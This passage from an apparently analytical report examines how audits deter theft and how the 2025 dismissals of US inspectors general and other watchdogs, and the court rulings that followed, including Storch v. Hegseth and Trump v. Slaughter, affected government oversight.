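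Legal punishment requires evidence that would stand up in court and a prosecutor willing to use it, and it deters officials only if they believe both exist. In the Indonesian villages, the evidence was usually too weak and prosecutions were rare, but the audits still had an effect. One reason may be that the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, where an official who had taken money might have to face his neighbours.

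Voters can punish an official only if he is standing again, they hear about the audit in time, and they care enough to change their vote. The Indonesian results fit this too, since an audit that was certain to happen brought missing money down to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending and the public could ask questions. Attendance rose by about 40%, but this alone did not measurably reduce the total amount of missing money.

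### The case against inspectors general

The best-known critique of American inspectors general is *Monitoring Government* (1993), by the political scientist Paul Light. Light argued that a government can hold its agencies to account by catching people who break rules, by rewarding good performance, or by giving agencies the staff and systems to do their jobs properly. Inspectors general had mostly chosen the first. This produced a steady supply of findings that politicians could take credit for, but Light saw little sign that it had made government more accountable.

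More than thirty years later, Eichenthal and colleagues similarly complain that arrests, indictments and money are still the main measures of an IG's performance, and that IGs therefore pay far more attention to what fails in government than to what works. They want IGs to focus on outcomes instead.

The prosecution count does not reflect the size of each crime. CIGIE's highlighted successes for fiscal 2025 included the conviction of a supervisor at the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the Capitol buildings, who stole copper and had to repay $73,747.65. His conviction counts the same as that of a contracting officer at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) who took part in a decade-long bribery scheme involving contracts worth over $550 million.

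Still, the Indonesian experiment gives some support to the routine checking that Light thought IGs overdid. The auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, yet the prospect of their visit cut missing money by almost a third. Villages with better paperwork also tended to have less money missing.

The charge that IGs miss major failures is harder to answer. The USAID bribery went on for ten years. In autumn 2023, journalists reported on a sexualised and abusive workplace at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The agency had its own IG, but the IG's office formed a team of auditors, investigators and lawyers to examine the allegations only after these reports.

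That inquiry is nevertheless one of the clearer successes. The team reported that certain senior officials had themselves behaved inappropriately and that some of their actions had failed to protect victims of harassment. None of the five officials it examined still works at the FDIC. CIGIE does not say how each of them left, so the report may not be the only reason they did.

Oversight failed at the Department of Homeland Security. In 2024 a panel of IGs found that the department's IG had abused his authority, engaged in substantial misconduct and undermined the independence of his office. Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, note that the panel put him forward for possible removal. (Dorgelo had worked in President Biden's budget office.) President Trump kept the IG in his post when he dismissed most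 of the other Senate-confirmed IGs in January 2025.

That same month, his office published the audit that questioned $8.1 billion. The office was performing very well by the figures in CIGIE's annual report. But an office can be very good at finding doubtful grant payments and unwilling to challenge the department's leaders, and the savings total would not show that unwillingness.

Critics also accuse IGs of softening their reports. This is difficult to prove from outside, because the public normally sees only the final version.

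### From road money to presidential power

The Indonesian and Brazilian studies show that audits can reduce the theft of public money. They provide much less evidence about whether an audit would restrain a president who misuses the powers of office.

In both countries, auditors from the national government examined local officials, who had no power to dismiss them. By contrast, a US inspector general who investigates something the president wanted is examining the person who can remove her. The studies therefore can show only what happens when a watchdog is already independent of the people it watches.

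Abuse of power is also harder to measure than missing gravel. Suppose a president presses a tax agency to audit a political opponent. The agency may follow every procedure, and the opponent may even owe some tax. The audit is an abuse because of the reason for it, which no physical measurement can reveal. IGs can investigate abuse of authority, but as Dorgelo and colleagues point out, it is not their job to question the merits of a policy goal. This limits them because a president can often describe what he wants as a policy.

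The penalties are also weaker for a president. Federal prosecutors work for the president, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. A president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Congress can impeach him, but impeachment depends on the same legislators who may have ignored the IG's report.

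The effect on officials below the president probably does carry over. A president needs them to sign orders, move money and open files, and they have careers to lose. They may also face prosecution under a later administration, unless the president pardons them. The FDIC case suggests that an IG can reach quite senior officials. But if an agency hands most of this work to AI systems, there are fewer officials for an audit to deter.

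## The 2025 removals of US watchdogs and the court rulings

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (IGs) without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Over the next two months, he dismissed officials at several other bodies that check the executive. Some of these officials had much stronger legal protection against removal than any IG at a large department.

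### The removals

| Date in 2025 | Official | What the statute said about removal |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | 17 inspectors general | Any reason, after notice to Congress |
| Late January | Three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Fixed terms, no stated limit on removal |
| February 7 | Hampton Dellinger, Special Counsel | For cause only |
| February 10 | Cathy Harris, member of the Merit Systems Protection Board | For cause only |
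| February 10 | David Huitema, director of the Office of Government Ethics | Fixed term, no stated limit on removal |
| February 11 | Paul Martin, inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) | Any reason, after notice to Congress |
| March | Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | For cause only |

The January dismissals came in a two-sentence email from the White House personnel office. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the departments then cut off the IGs' access to their devices, networks and buildings. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the firings included all but two of the Cabinet departments' IGs. One of the two who stayed was the homeland security IG, whom a panel of other IGs had found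 guilty of substantial misconduct.

Counts of the dismissed IGs range from 15 to "nearly 20", mostly because they cover different dates. *The Washington Post* reported "at least 15" the next day, when the full list was not yet clear. Later reports put the number dismissed that night at 17. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 for the early part of the term, probably because it includes Martin. "Nearly 20" could be either number rounded up. On the count of 18, the president removed the holders of more than half of the 33 posts of this kind.

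These figures exclude acting IGs. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* reports that the president had also replaced the acting heads of three IG offices by September 2025. One of them, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts.

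### The stated reasons and the criticism

The administration has given several explanations. In the email, it cited "changing priorities", according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The president told reporters that he did not know the IGs, but that some people thought some were unfair or not doing their jobs. He called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do". In a statement, the White House called the IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies.

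These explanations are not very consistent with each other. Changing priorities might justify replacing someone who makes policy, but IGs are not supposed to make policy. Removing them at the start of a presidency was also far from standard, since the custom after 1981 had been to leave them in place. The charge of partisanship is hard to reconcile with the fact that Trump himself had appointed several of them in his first term, including Hannibal Ware at the Small Business Administration and Mark Greenblatt at the Interior Department. Phyllis Fong had been the Agriculture Department's IG since 2002. Some of the 17 may still have been bad at their jobs, but the administration did not give the case-specific reasons that the 2022 law requires.

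The criticism came from both parties. Charles Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the president asking for the notice and reasons he had not given. Eight months later he had not replied.

Many critics thought the president was removing the people who would have examined his later actions. The evidence is strongest in Martin's case. His office reported on February 10 that the administration's cuts at USAID had damaged the agency's ability to oversee humanitarian aid, and he lost his job the next day. The timing doesn't prove the motive, but other IGs would have noticed it. The January dismissals are harder to interpret because they came before any IG could have reported on the new administration.

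### The other watchdogs

Dellinger led the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees from retaliation when they report wrongdoing. It is separate from the special counsels the Justice Department appoints to run sensitive criminal investigations. An employee who complains to an IG may depend on this office if her manager then tries to fire her. The office investigates and can bring her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works like a court for federal employment disputes.

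After Dellinger's dismissal, District Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily reinstated him as head of the Office of Special Counsel, and he challenged the government's mass firing of recently hired staff. On March 5 the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the Agriculture Department to take back thousands of them for 45 days.

Jackson ruled on March 1 that Dellinger's own dismissal was unlawful, because the president had given no cause and the office could not do its job without independence. On March 5 an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect while it considered the case. Dellinger dropped the case the next day, saying that his chances at the Supreme Court were poor and that his office would suffer in the meantime.

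Harris fought her removal for longer. Lower courts reinstated her, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the president to keep her out during the litigation. In September it refused to speed up her appeal, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, and chose Slaughter's case to decide the general question. An appeals court later ruled that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of Harris's board. The Supreme Court let that decision stand the day after it ruled against Slaughter, according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026).

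The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including electronic surveillance, for their effect on privacy. It can publish and advise but cannot order an agency to change anything. Two of its three dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The board's statute does not limit the removal of members, but a district judge inferred a limit from the board's purpose and ruled for them in May 2025. An appeals court put his ruling on hold that summer.

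Huitema had been in office for less than two months when the president dismissed him from the Office of Government Ethics. He had a five-year term but no explicit protection against removal, and he did not go to court.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the 17 removed IGs sued on February 12, 2025. The case is named after Robert Storch, the IG at the Department of Defense. The eight argued that the president had broken the Inspector General Act twice, by not notifying Congress of the removals and by not giving specific reasons for them. They asked the court to declare that they were still the lawful IGs, to stop their departments from obstructing them, and to award back pay.

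Eric Soskin, whom the president had removed as the Transportation Department's inspector general, filed a brief supporting the government. Florida and Tennessee also filed briefs, as did a group of senators who supported the fired inspectors general.

Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief two days after the IGs sued. In March she asked the lawyers what reinstatement would achieve, since the IGs might serve only another 30 days and spend them on administrative leave. While she considered the case, Trump nominated successors for several of the posts. The Senate had confirmed one successor, at the Department of Veterans Affairs, by the time she ruled on September 24.

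The law required the president to give Congress notice and detailed reasons, and he had given neither. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," Reyes wrote in the first part of the ruling.

She still refused to put the IGs back. A court will normally issue an injunction only if the person asking for it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning an injury that the court could not make good later, for example with money. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* sets out how she applied this test:

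1. The president may remove an IG for any reason, and the plaintiffs did not dispute it.
2. If he had followed the law, they would have kept their jobs for another 30 days.
3. Losing 30 days of work is not irreparable harm.
4. If she reinstated them, he could send Congress a proper notice and remove them again a month later.

Reyes called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She thought the plaintiffs made compelling arguments for reinstatement but that precedent left her no choice. She wrote that they "deserved better from their government".

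Under this reasoning, breaking the notice rule carries almost no penalty. The 30 days are mainly for Congress's benefit, so Congress lost more from the missing notice than the IGs did, but only the IGs sued, and their loss was too small to justify an injunction. If a court decides that the violation deprived them only of the notice period, the government might owe each of them about a month's pay.

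Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional. The government had argued that the rule interferes with the president's power to dismiss officials. The Supreme Court was about to hear Slaughter's case, and Reyes described the precedents that limit presidential removals as on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice". She paused the case before her, including the claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled.

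The case resumed in July 2026. Both sides intended to ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and Reyes told them to arrange a conference for the week of August 24. When the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket, on July 22, the IGs had won a finding that the president broke the law but had not won money or reinstatement.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. It has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may come from one party. When Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, its two remaining Democrats, he told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the only grounds the statute allowed.

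Slaughter won in the lower courts because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the same protection for members of the same commission. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion.

Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president cannot run the government alone, so he needs officers to act for him, and he can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. Roberts cited the first Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the new departments and concluded that the president could. He also relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case in which the Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent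 to remove a postmaster.

The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion by finding that the FTC used "no part of the executive power". Roberts considered that finding indefensible. The FTC writes rules that bind companies, judges alleged violations in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, and he classed all three as executive functions. The Court had been narrowing the 1935 precedent for decades, and now it overruled what remained.

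Roberts also questioned whether independent agencies were ever independent in a useful sense. He argued that protecting officials from the president often just makes them more responsive to Congress. Voters also find it harder to tell whom to blame. This is a serious objection to the usual case for independent commissions, but it is less persuasive against a watchdog whose job includes reporting to Congress.

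Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention the removal of executive officers by the president, and argued that this leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had been creating commissions of this kind since 1887. Roberts replied that long practice cannot make a law constitutional. The Court had rejected a similar argument in 1983, when it struck down a type of congressional veto that appeared in nearly 300 provisions.

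The two sides also disagreed about whether the FTC had changed since 1935. Sotomayor argued that the agency could already investigate, make rules and enforce them in 1935, so the Court at that time had known what it was protecting. She quoted that Court's view that an official whom someone else can dismiss at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". The majority did not really dispute this, but held that officials who use the president's power are not supposed to be independent of him.

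Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave these commissions power to make rules and decide disputes as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it expected them to be independent. The president now controls all of those powers. He could veto a bill to take them back, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to pass it. Gorsuch wants the courts themselves to return the powers to Congress and the judiciary.

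Roberts left several questions open in a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join. He did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. He also did not fully define executive power, though he suggested it might exclude, for example, powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress to legislate. Elsewhere he wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, so long as it does not impose them on the president.

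### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. In 2025 the president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. The law allows him to remove a governor only for cause, and a district court had ordered that Cook stay in office while she fought the case.

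The Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. Roberts, who again wrote the opinion, concluded that Cook should have had a chance to answer the accusation before losing her job, and that the government's reading would turn a for-cause rule into employment at will, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much the Court decided. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling upheld the governors' protection as constitutional because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy describes a narrower decision about how the statute works, which applies while the litigation continues. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote that the president might still be able to lawfully remove Cook for cause. In the Slaughter case, Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary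 policy should escape the general rule.

Cook stayed in office because the president needed a valid reason to remove her and had to let her respond. An IG at a large department has neither protection. The president must give Congress the reasons for removing an IG, but the IG has no right to contest them.

### What the ruling means for inspectors general

The IGs of large departments never had for-cause protection, so *Slaughter* did not take it away, but the ruling does make it harder for Congress to give them that protection. Supporters of that reform could point out that IGs do not regulate or sue companies, and that much of their work is conducting investigations and informing Congress. This resembles the work that Roberts set aside.

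But the argument has weaknesses. IGs work inside executive departments and report to their heads as well as to Congress. Some of their agents can make arrests. Roberts also called investigative powers "quintessentially executive" in his criticism of the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how the ruling affects Congress's options for IGs.

The existing notice rule is less likely to be struck down than a for-cause rule would be. The FTC's statute limited the reasons for which a president could dismiss a commissioner, whereas the Inspector General Act lets him act for any reason if he explains it and waits 30 days. A judge could see this as a modest procedural requirement, but the government can argue that a compulsory wait is inconsistent with Roberts's holding that the president must be able to remove subordinates "at will". Reyes may have to settle the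 question before she can award back pay.

IGs appointed by agency heads may count as "inferior officers", the Constitution's term for officials who have significant authority but work under a more senior appointee. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads, which would support the strict rules protecting the Postal Service's IG. But the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* raises doubts about such restrictions, and about whether the president could dismiss these officials himself without going through the agency.

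The ruling helps the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in one respect. The GAO is part of the legislative branch, so it looks like the kind of independent agency that Roberts said Congress may have, as long as the agency does not use executive power. A watchdog that could order a department to stop an activity would therefore be much more vulnerable than one that only reports.

### Career staff

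Most auditors and investigators are career employees, and civil service laws protect them from arbitrary dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language about removing subordinates was "extraordinarily broad". She thought it could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

Judge Michael Nachmanoff, the first to consider this after *Slaughter*, disagreed in July 2026. The administration had fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in February 2025, and argued that the Constitution prevented Congress from protecting her. Nachmanoff ruled that the 1886 precedent still stood and that Comans kept her protection whether she was an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. Baker and colleagues agree with him, arguing that the president already controls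 such officials through superiors who can overrule them and whom he can now dismiss.

A fired federal employee must normally take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court. Nachmanoff let Comans skip the Board because the administration had relied on the Constitution, rather than civil service law, to fire her. Judge Jesse Furman reached the same conclusion about jurisdiction in the case of Maurene Comey, a fired federal prosecutor.

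This route may not help many people. It was open to Comans only because the administration had not claimed to be acting under the civil service law, and it could make that claim next time. The employee would then have to start at the board, whose members the president can dismiss. The board's two remaining members have also decided that they have no power to hear cases brought by anyone an agency can describe as an inferior officer. Baker and colleagues note that the board no longer calls itself "independent" in its public descriptions.

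## What happened to the watchdog offices after the removals

When a president dismisses an inspector general (IG), the office keeps its legal powers and most of its auditors. But since January 2025, many of these offices have lost staff and access to records, and have published less. The removals explain only part of this, because the administration was also cutting staff across the government.

### Independence: empty posts and new appointees

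Three groups critical of the removals have published vacancy figures: the Partnership for Public Service in Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, the advocacy group Public Citizen in Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability* (2026), and the ethics group CREW in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*.

| Date | Share vacant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32% of Senate-confirmed posts | Piper |
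| October 2025 | More than 75% of presidentially appointed posts | Pasternak |
| End of 2025 | 55% of 38 presidentially appointed posts | CREW |
| First half of 2026 | Over 70% of Senate-confirmed posts | Piper |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since the Senate had been filling posts in the meantime. Piper does not give the total number of posts, so it is hard to tell whether he counted different ones. Either way, the vacancy rate was far higher than when the president took office.

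CREW also counted all 72 IG posts, including those that agency heads fill, and found 29 vacant at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 39. The president fills about 21 of those 29. Some had been empty for years, such as the Treasury post, which has had no confirmed IG since 2019. But most vacancies began in the president's second term, and he sent the Senate only nine nominees in 2025.

Six of the first eight new IGs had held political or policy jobs under Trump, according to a Government Executive count cited by Pasternak. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now audit. Cheryl Mason, the Veterans Affairs IG, had advised that department's secretary; John Walk, the Agriculture Department's IG, had advised the agriculture secretary; and Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's IG, had advised the Director of National Intelligence. The law does not bar a secretary's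 former adviser from becoming an IG.

Some of the new inspectors general (IGs) have openly supported the president. At his confirmation hearing, the health department's IG, Thomas March Bell, promised to "support the initiatives of President Trump" and the health secretary. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who is now the Labor Department's IG, appeared with the president at a campaign event and told the audience to vote Republican, according to the news outlet NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

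The administration has also placed political appointees in positions below the IG (Government Executive, *Federal oversight faces ‘structural conflict’ as political appointees enter IG offices*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service calls this a marked departure from past practice. In the summer of 2026, the president nominated Dennis Kirk as IG of the Interior Department. Kirk had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and was reportedly already working in the IG's office as a political appointee (Newhouse, *Project 2025 contributor nominated for government watchdog position*, 2026). Such an appointee can influence an office without the Senate vetting that an IG receives, especially under an acting IG.

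### Access: databases, staff lists and an organisation chart

In March 2026 the homeland security IG, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Cuffari is an unlikely critic of the administration, since the president kept him on despite the misconduct finding against him.

Pasternak quotes the letter and lists at least eight databases that the department had closed to Cuffari's investigators. They included records on immigration enforcement, border crossings and airline passengers, and one covered the department's own employees and contractors. Cuffari told Congress that the department was holding up a criminal investigation with national security implications. A month earlier, the department's general counsel had asked for a list of the office's open audits and investigations and suggested that the secretary could shut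 investigations down. NOTUS reports that the department delayed or refused the office's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference".

An IG whose department refuses access can do little except complain to the department's head and to Congress. René Rocque, the acting IG at the Education Department, did both in May 2025. Her office was reviewing the effects of the department's staff cuts and had met "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" for six weeks. The president replaced her less than two weeks after her letter to Congress.

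Her office finished the review anyway, and the final report has a section on its "scope limitation", an auditor's formal statement that the findings are incomplete because evidence was missing or withheld. Suppose auditors want to know whether a unit that pays out student aid still has enough people to check the payments. They need to know who worked there before and after the cuts and who took over each duty. If the department withholds the staff lists, the auditors can describe the layoffs, but they can't say whether anyone checks the payments. They write down what they asked for, what they received and which questions they could not answer.

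The caveat stops readers from mistaking a lack of findings for a clean result, and it gives Congress a specific refusal to ask about. But it does the department little harm, and the withheld records may have been much more damaging. In August 2026 the same office published another report with a similar caveat because the department would not supply an organisation chart.

Pasternak describes a related case at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance. Reuters reported that the agency's director had violated ethics rules by bypassing the agency's IG when sending prosecutors allegations of mortgage fraud against the president's opponents. According to press reports, the president removed the acting IG, Joe Allen, in November 2025 as Allen was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. Two acting IGs have now lost their jobs around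 the time they complained about access, so others may well decide not to complain.

### Detection: fewer staff and fewer reports

The most detailed figures on output come from the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), published in July and revised in August. It uses the twice-yearly reports that offices of inspectors general (OIGs) in the Cabinet departments send to Congress, and compares the first half of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026) with the average for 2020–2024. Its staffing numbers come from federal personnel data.

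The average department's OIG issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Eleven OIGs issued fewer audit reports than usual and two issued more. The Education Department's OIG had the largest drop in audit reports, 66%. Investigative reports fell in eight of the 11 departments with comparable data.

By the end of May 2026, the average Cabinet department's OIG had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. Pasternak reports a drop of about 12%, but his figures are a few months older and add up staff across all OIGs, so large offices count for more. In his data, the Treasury OIG shrank from 224 people to 156, while the much larger Defense Department OIG shrank from 1,874 to 1,616.

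The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

| OIG | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The number of reports fell about twice as much as the number of staff. The Partnership attributes this to short-staffed offices dropping investigations first, since the law leaves most of them to an IG's discretion. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if an IG wanted fewer investigations.

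*Trump fired the watchdogs. Their replacements have a different mission*, a press article that a Democratic congressman reposted, reports that some new IGs have also concentrated on alleged fraud in the states instead of on their own agencies. IGs can properly examine how states spend federal money, but if the article is right, this work leaves them less time to check their own departments.

### Publication: late reports, cut passages and missing websites

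Inspectors general's twice-yearly reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, up from 53 before. A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 probably caused much of the delay, and the next set of reports came out at about the usual speed. The delays lasted longer at Homeland Security's watchdog office, whose report took nine months, about five months longer than the law allows, and whose next one had still not appeared by mid-August 2026. The office blamed shutdowns, three of which had affected it that year. Outsiders can't always tell whether the inspector general or the agency head delayed a report.

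NOTUS gives a closer view of publication at the Veterans Affairs OIG. Much of its account comes from anonymous employees, but Mason confirmed several of the changes in an interview:

- The office used to publish early alerts about particularly serious problems. The secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff, and Mason ended them. She called the alerts burdensome and said they had little impact.
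- It used to give congressional committees a week's notice of important reports and offer a briefing. Mason now briefs them only as a report comes out, and only if they ask.
- Mason limited what reports said about staff shortages. She told NOTUS that she was waiting for the department to set out its workforce goals, and that medical staff who reported shortages were offering a "perception", which made their accounts "hearsay".
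- She removed whole sections from at least one report, according to drafts that NOTUS obtained. They dealt with the effects of losing primary care doctors. Mason told her staff that the subject was outside the report's scope.

Employees also told NOTUS that Mason delayed reports on the department's long-troubled electronic health records and asked whether they could report problems to the department's leaders without publishing them. "It's not about 'gotcha' with the department," Mason said. She says her office remains independent and that she passes the secretary's concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions herself.

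Some of this is defensible. An auditor should look for records that support what a doctor says about shortages, and an IG is entitled to overrule her staff. But interviews are ordinary audit evidence, and waiting for a department to define its goals lets the department decide when anyone may criticise it. The changes to alerts and briefings all favour the department, which learns of problems first and faces fewer early questions about them.

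The public had more trouble finding any IG reports in the autumn of 2025. Funds held by CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, do not expire at the end of the year, but CIGIE cannot spend them until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases them, a step called apportionment. In September, OMB told CIGIE that it would release nothing for fiscal 2026.

CIGIE's acting chair, Tammy Hull, warned Congress on September 27 that Oversight.gov and 28 OIG websites would be disrupted on October 1, and that people would no longer be able to use those sites to report wrongdoing anonymously. The sites went offline and CIGIE furloughed 25 employees. The government shutdown began at about the same time, but it does not explain the outage or the furloughs, because CIGIE already had the money in its account.

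Two senior Republican senators, Charles Grassley and Susan Collins, objected in writing, and OMB released money in November. CREW reported early the next year that OMB had released only a fraction of the funding. Some House Republicans have since backed a bill to abolish CIGIE.

### Consequence: Congress and GAO

The senators' letter may have helped because they belonged to the president's party and one of them, Collins, chaired the committee that writes spending bills. Democrats had less success with a broader complaint. Government Executive's *House Dems* (2025) reports that in August 2025 all the Democrats on the House oversight committee wrote to two dozen agencies to demand that they cooperate with their IGs. As the minority, they could not force the agencies to answer. Cuffari sent his letter about the eight databases seven months later.

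Congress has done more to protect IGs' funding. Piper found that it had kept average funding for Cabinet departments' OIGs from falling since fiscal 2024, despite the president's requests for cuts. The president's 2027 budget again proposed cuts, this time averaging 12% from 2024 levels, with 28% cuts at Interior and Justice. The Transportation Department's OIG used its right to comment to tell Congress that a 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" its work.

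The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has also had trouble getting information from agencies. One employee told NOTUS that the office "definitely did not start a couple jobs last year" because they would have gone nowhere. Staff have instead turned to former agency employees and informal contacts for information. Some agencies refuse to answer inquiries that began with a Democratic member of Congress. Staff also spend extra time on the tone of reports because they are nervous about the administration's reaction. In November 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, rebuffed GAO's review of her plan to relocate employees and called its findings a partisan attack, according to Government Executive.

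Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General since December 2025, was still leading GAO in early December 2026, while Eric Ueland, the president's nominee from OMB, waited for a Senate vote. At his hearing, Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had worked for. "I'm not here as a plant," he said (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He also said he had barely discussed the job with his boss, OMB director Russell Vought. Vought has called GAO "hyper partisan", according to Krawzak, and claims that its legal opinions depend on which party holds the White House.

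### How much the removals explain

The timing gives only weak support for the idea that the IGs' offices did less because the president fired them. CIGIE's totals show only 2% fewer audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2025, which ended eight months after the January dismissals, than in the year before. Audits often take many months, so a new IG's decisions might not affect the count until later, but the same is true of staff cuts.

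Watchdog offices also lost staff where no IG was dismissed. The Treasury had no confirmed IG to dismiss, but its OIG lost almost a third of its staff and issued less than half its usual number of investigative reports. Homeland Security kept its IG, and his office still lost 12% of its staff. Early retirements and unfilled jobs reduced staff throughout the government. The fall in audit reports is no larger than the fall in staff, so staffing alone could account for it.

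The 43-day shutdown may also have reduced the number of reports. It covered almost a quarter of the six months in which the Partnership counted them, and offices that sent auditors home would have finished less work even with a full staff and a confirmed IG. The Partnership mentions the shutdown when it discusses late reports but not when it discusses the drop in the number of reports.

The removals and the staff cuts are connected. Inspectors general hire their own staff, and a confirmed one might have fought harder to replace people who left. Piper notes that the five departmental inspector general offices facing the steepest combined cuts had all lost their leaders early in the administration and had no nominee pending. He thinks this was deliberate, but the pattern could also arise if offices without a permanent leader were less able to defend themselves. No published study separates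 these effects, but the staff cuts probably explain more of the fall in the number of reports, and the new appointees more of the change in what the reports cover.

A count of reports can't show changes of that kind, because the Veterans Affairs report that lost whole sections still counts as one report, as does an audit with a scope limitation. The Partnership acknowledges that it measured "counts, not content", though it sees little reason to think OIGs are now writing fewer but more ambitious reports.

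Some investigations also remain unpublished. NOTUS reports that soon after arriving at the Labor Department's OIG, D'Esposito fired the career official who led its investigations. That official had been leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by the labor secretary, who has since left, and the office had still not published the result when NOTUS reported this. D'Esposito's office did not comment. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) found that few IGs had published investigations into alleged illegality or self-dealing by the administration in its first nine months. But nine months is a short time for such work. The Pentagon's inquiry into a single Signal chat took about that long.

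The administration says it has improved oversight. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the president was "restoring integrity and transparency" and called his nominees highly qualified. His appointees point to work against fraud. In March 2026 the president set up an anti-fraud task force that includes IGs, and one acting IG called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community", as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Despite firings, acting IG says it’s “the best time”*. Catching fraud is a central part of an IG's job, and successful prosecutions did rise in fiscal 2025, although many of those cases began earlier.

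Brian Harrison, the career official whom the president made acting IG at the housing department, told staff that Congress meant an IG to be "the strong right arm of the secretary" and that independence should reduce friction. The Senate committee behind the 1978 law had accepted that friction as worthwhile, though an IG who works well with managers may get more recommendations adopted.

The offices have also continued to publish critical findings. Ten months after the president dismissed its head, the Defense Department's OIG found that the defense secretary had broken the department's rules. In October 2026 the OIG at the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service, listed staffing losses among the agency's main problems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026). The following month, Government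 Executive reported that a watchdog had found the State Department made a series of mistakes when it cancelled nearly 400 contracts in 2025. The last two reports criticise the results of the administration's own cuts, which would be surprising if the White House controlled every office.

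## How governments in other countries neutralised their watchdogs

President Trump dismissed American watchdogs openly and all at once. Governments elsewhere have often been more careful about procedure. Some waited for a watchdog's term to end and chose a friendlier successor, and others closed the office. In Turkey, parliament had to debate a budget without the audit reports it was supposed to receive.

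| Method | Case | Later court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a loyalist | Hungary's State Audit Office, from 2010 | None |
| Abolishing the office | Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011 | Breach of EU law (2014) |
| Abolishing the office | Mexico's transparency institute, 2024–25 | None |
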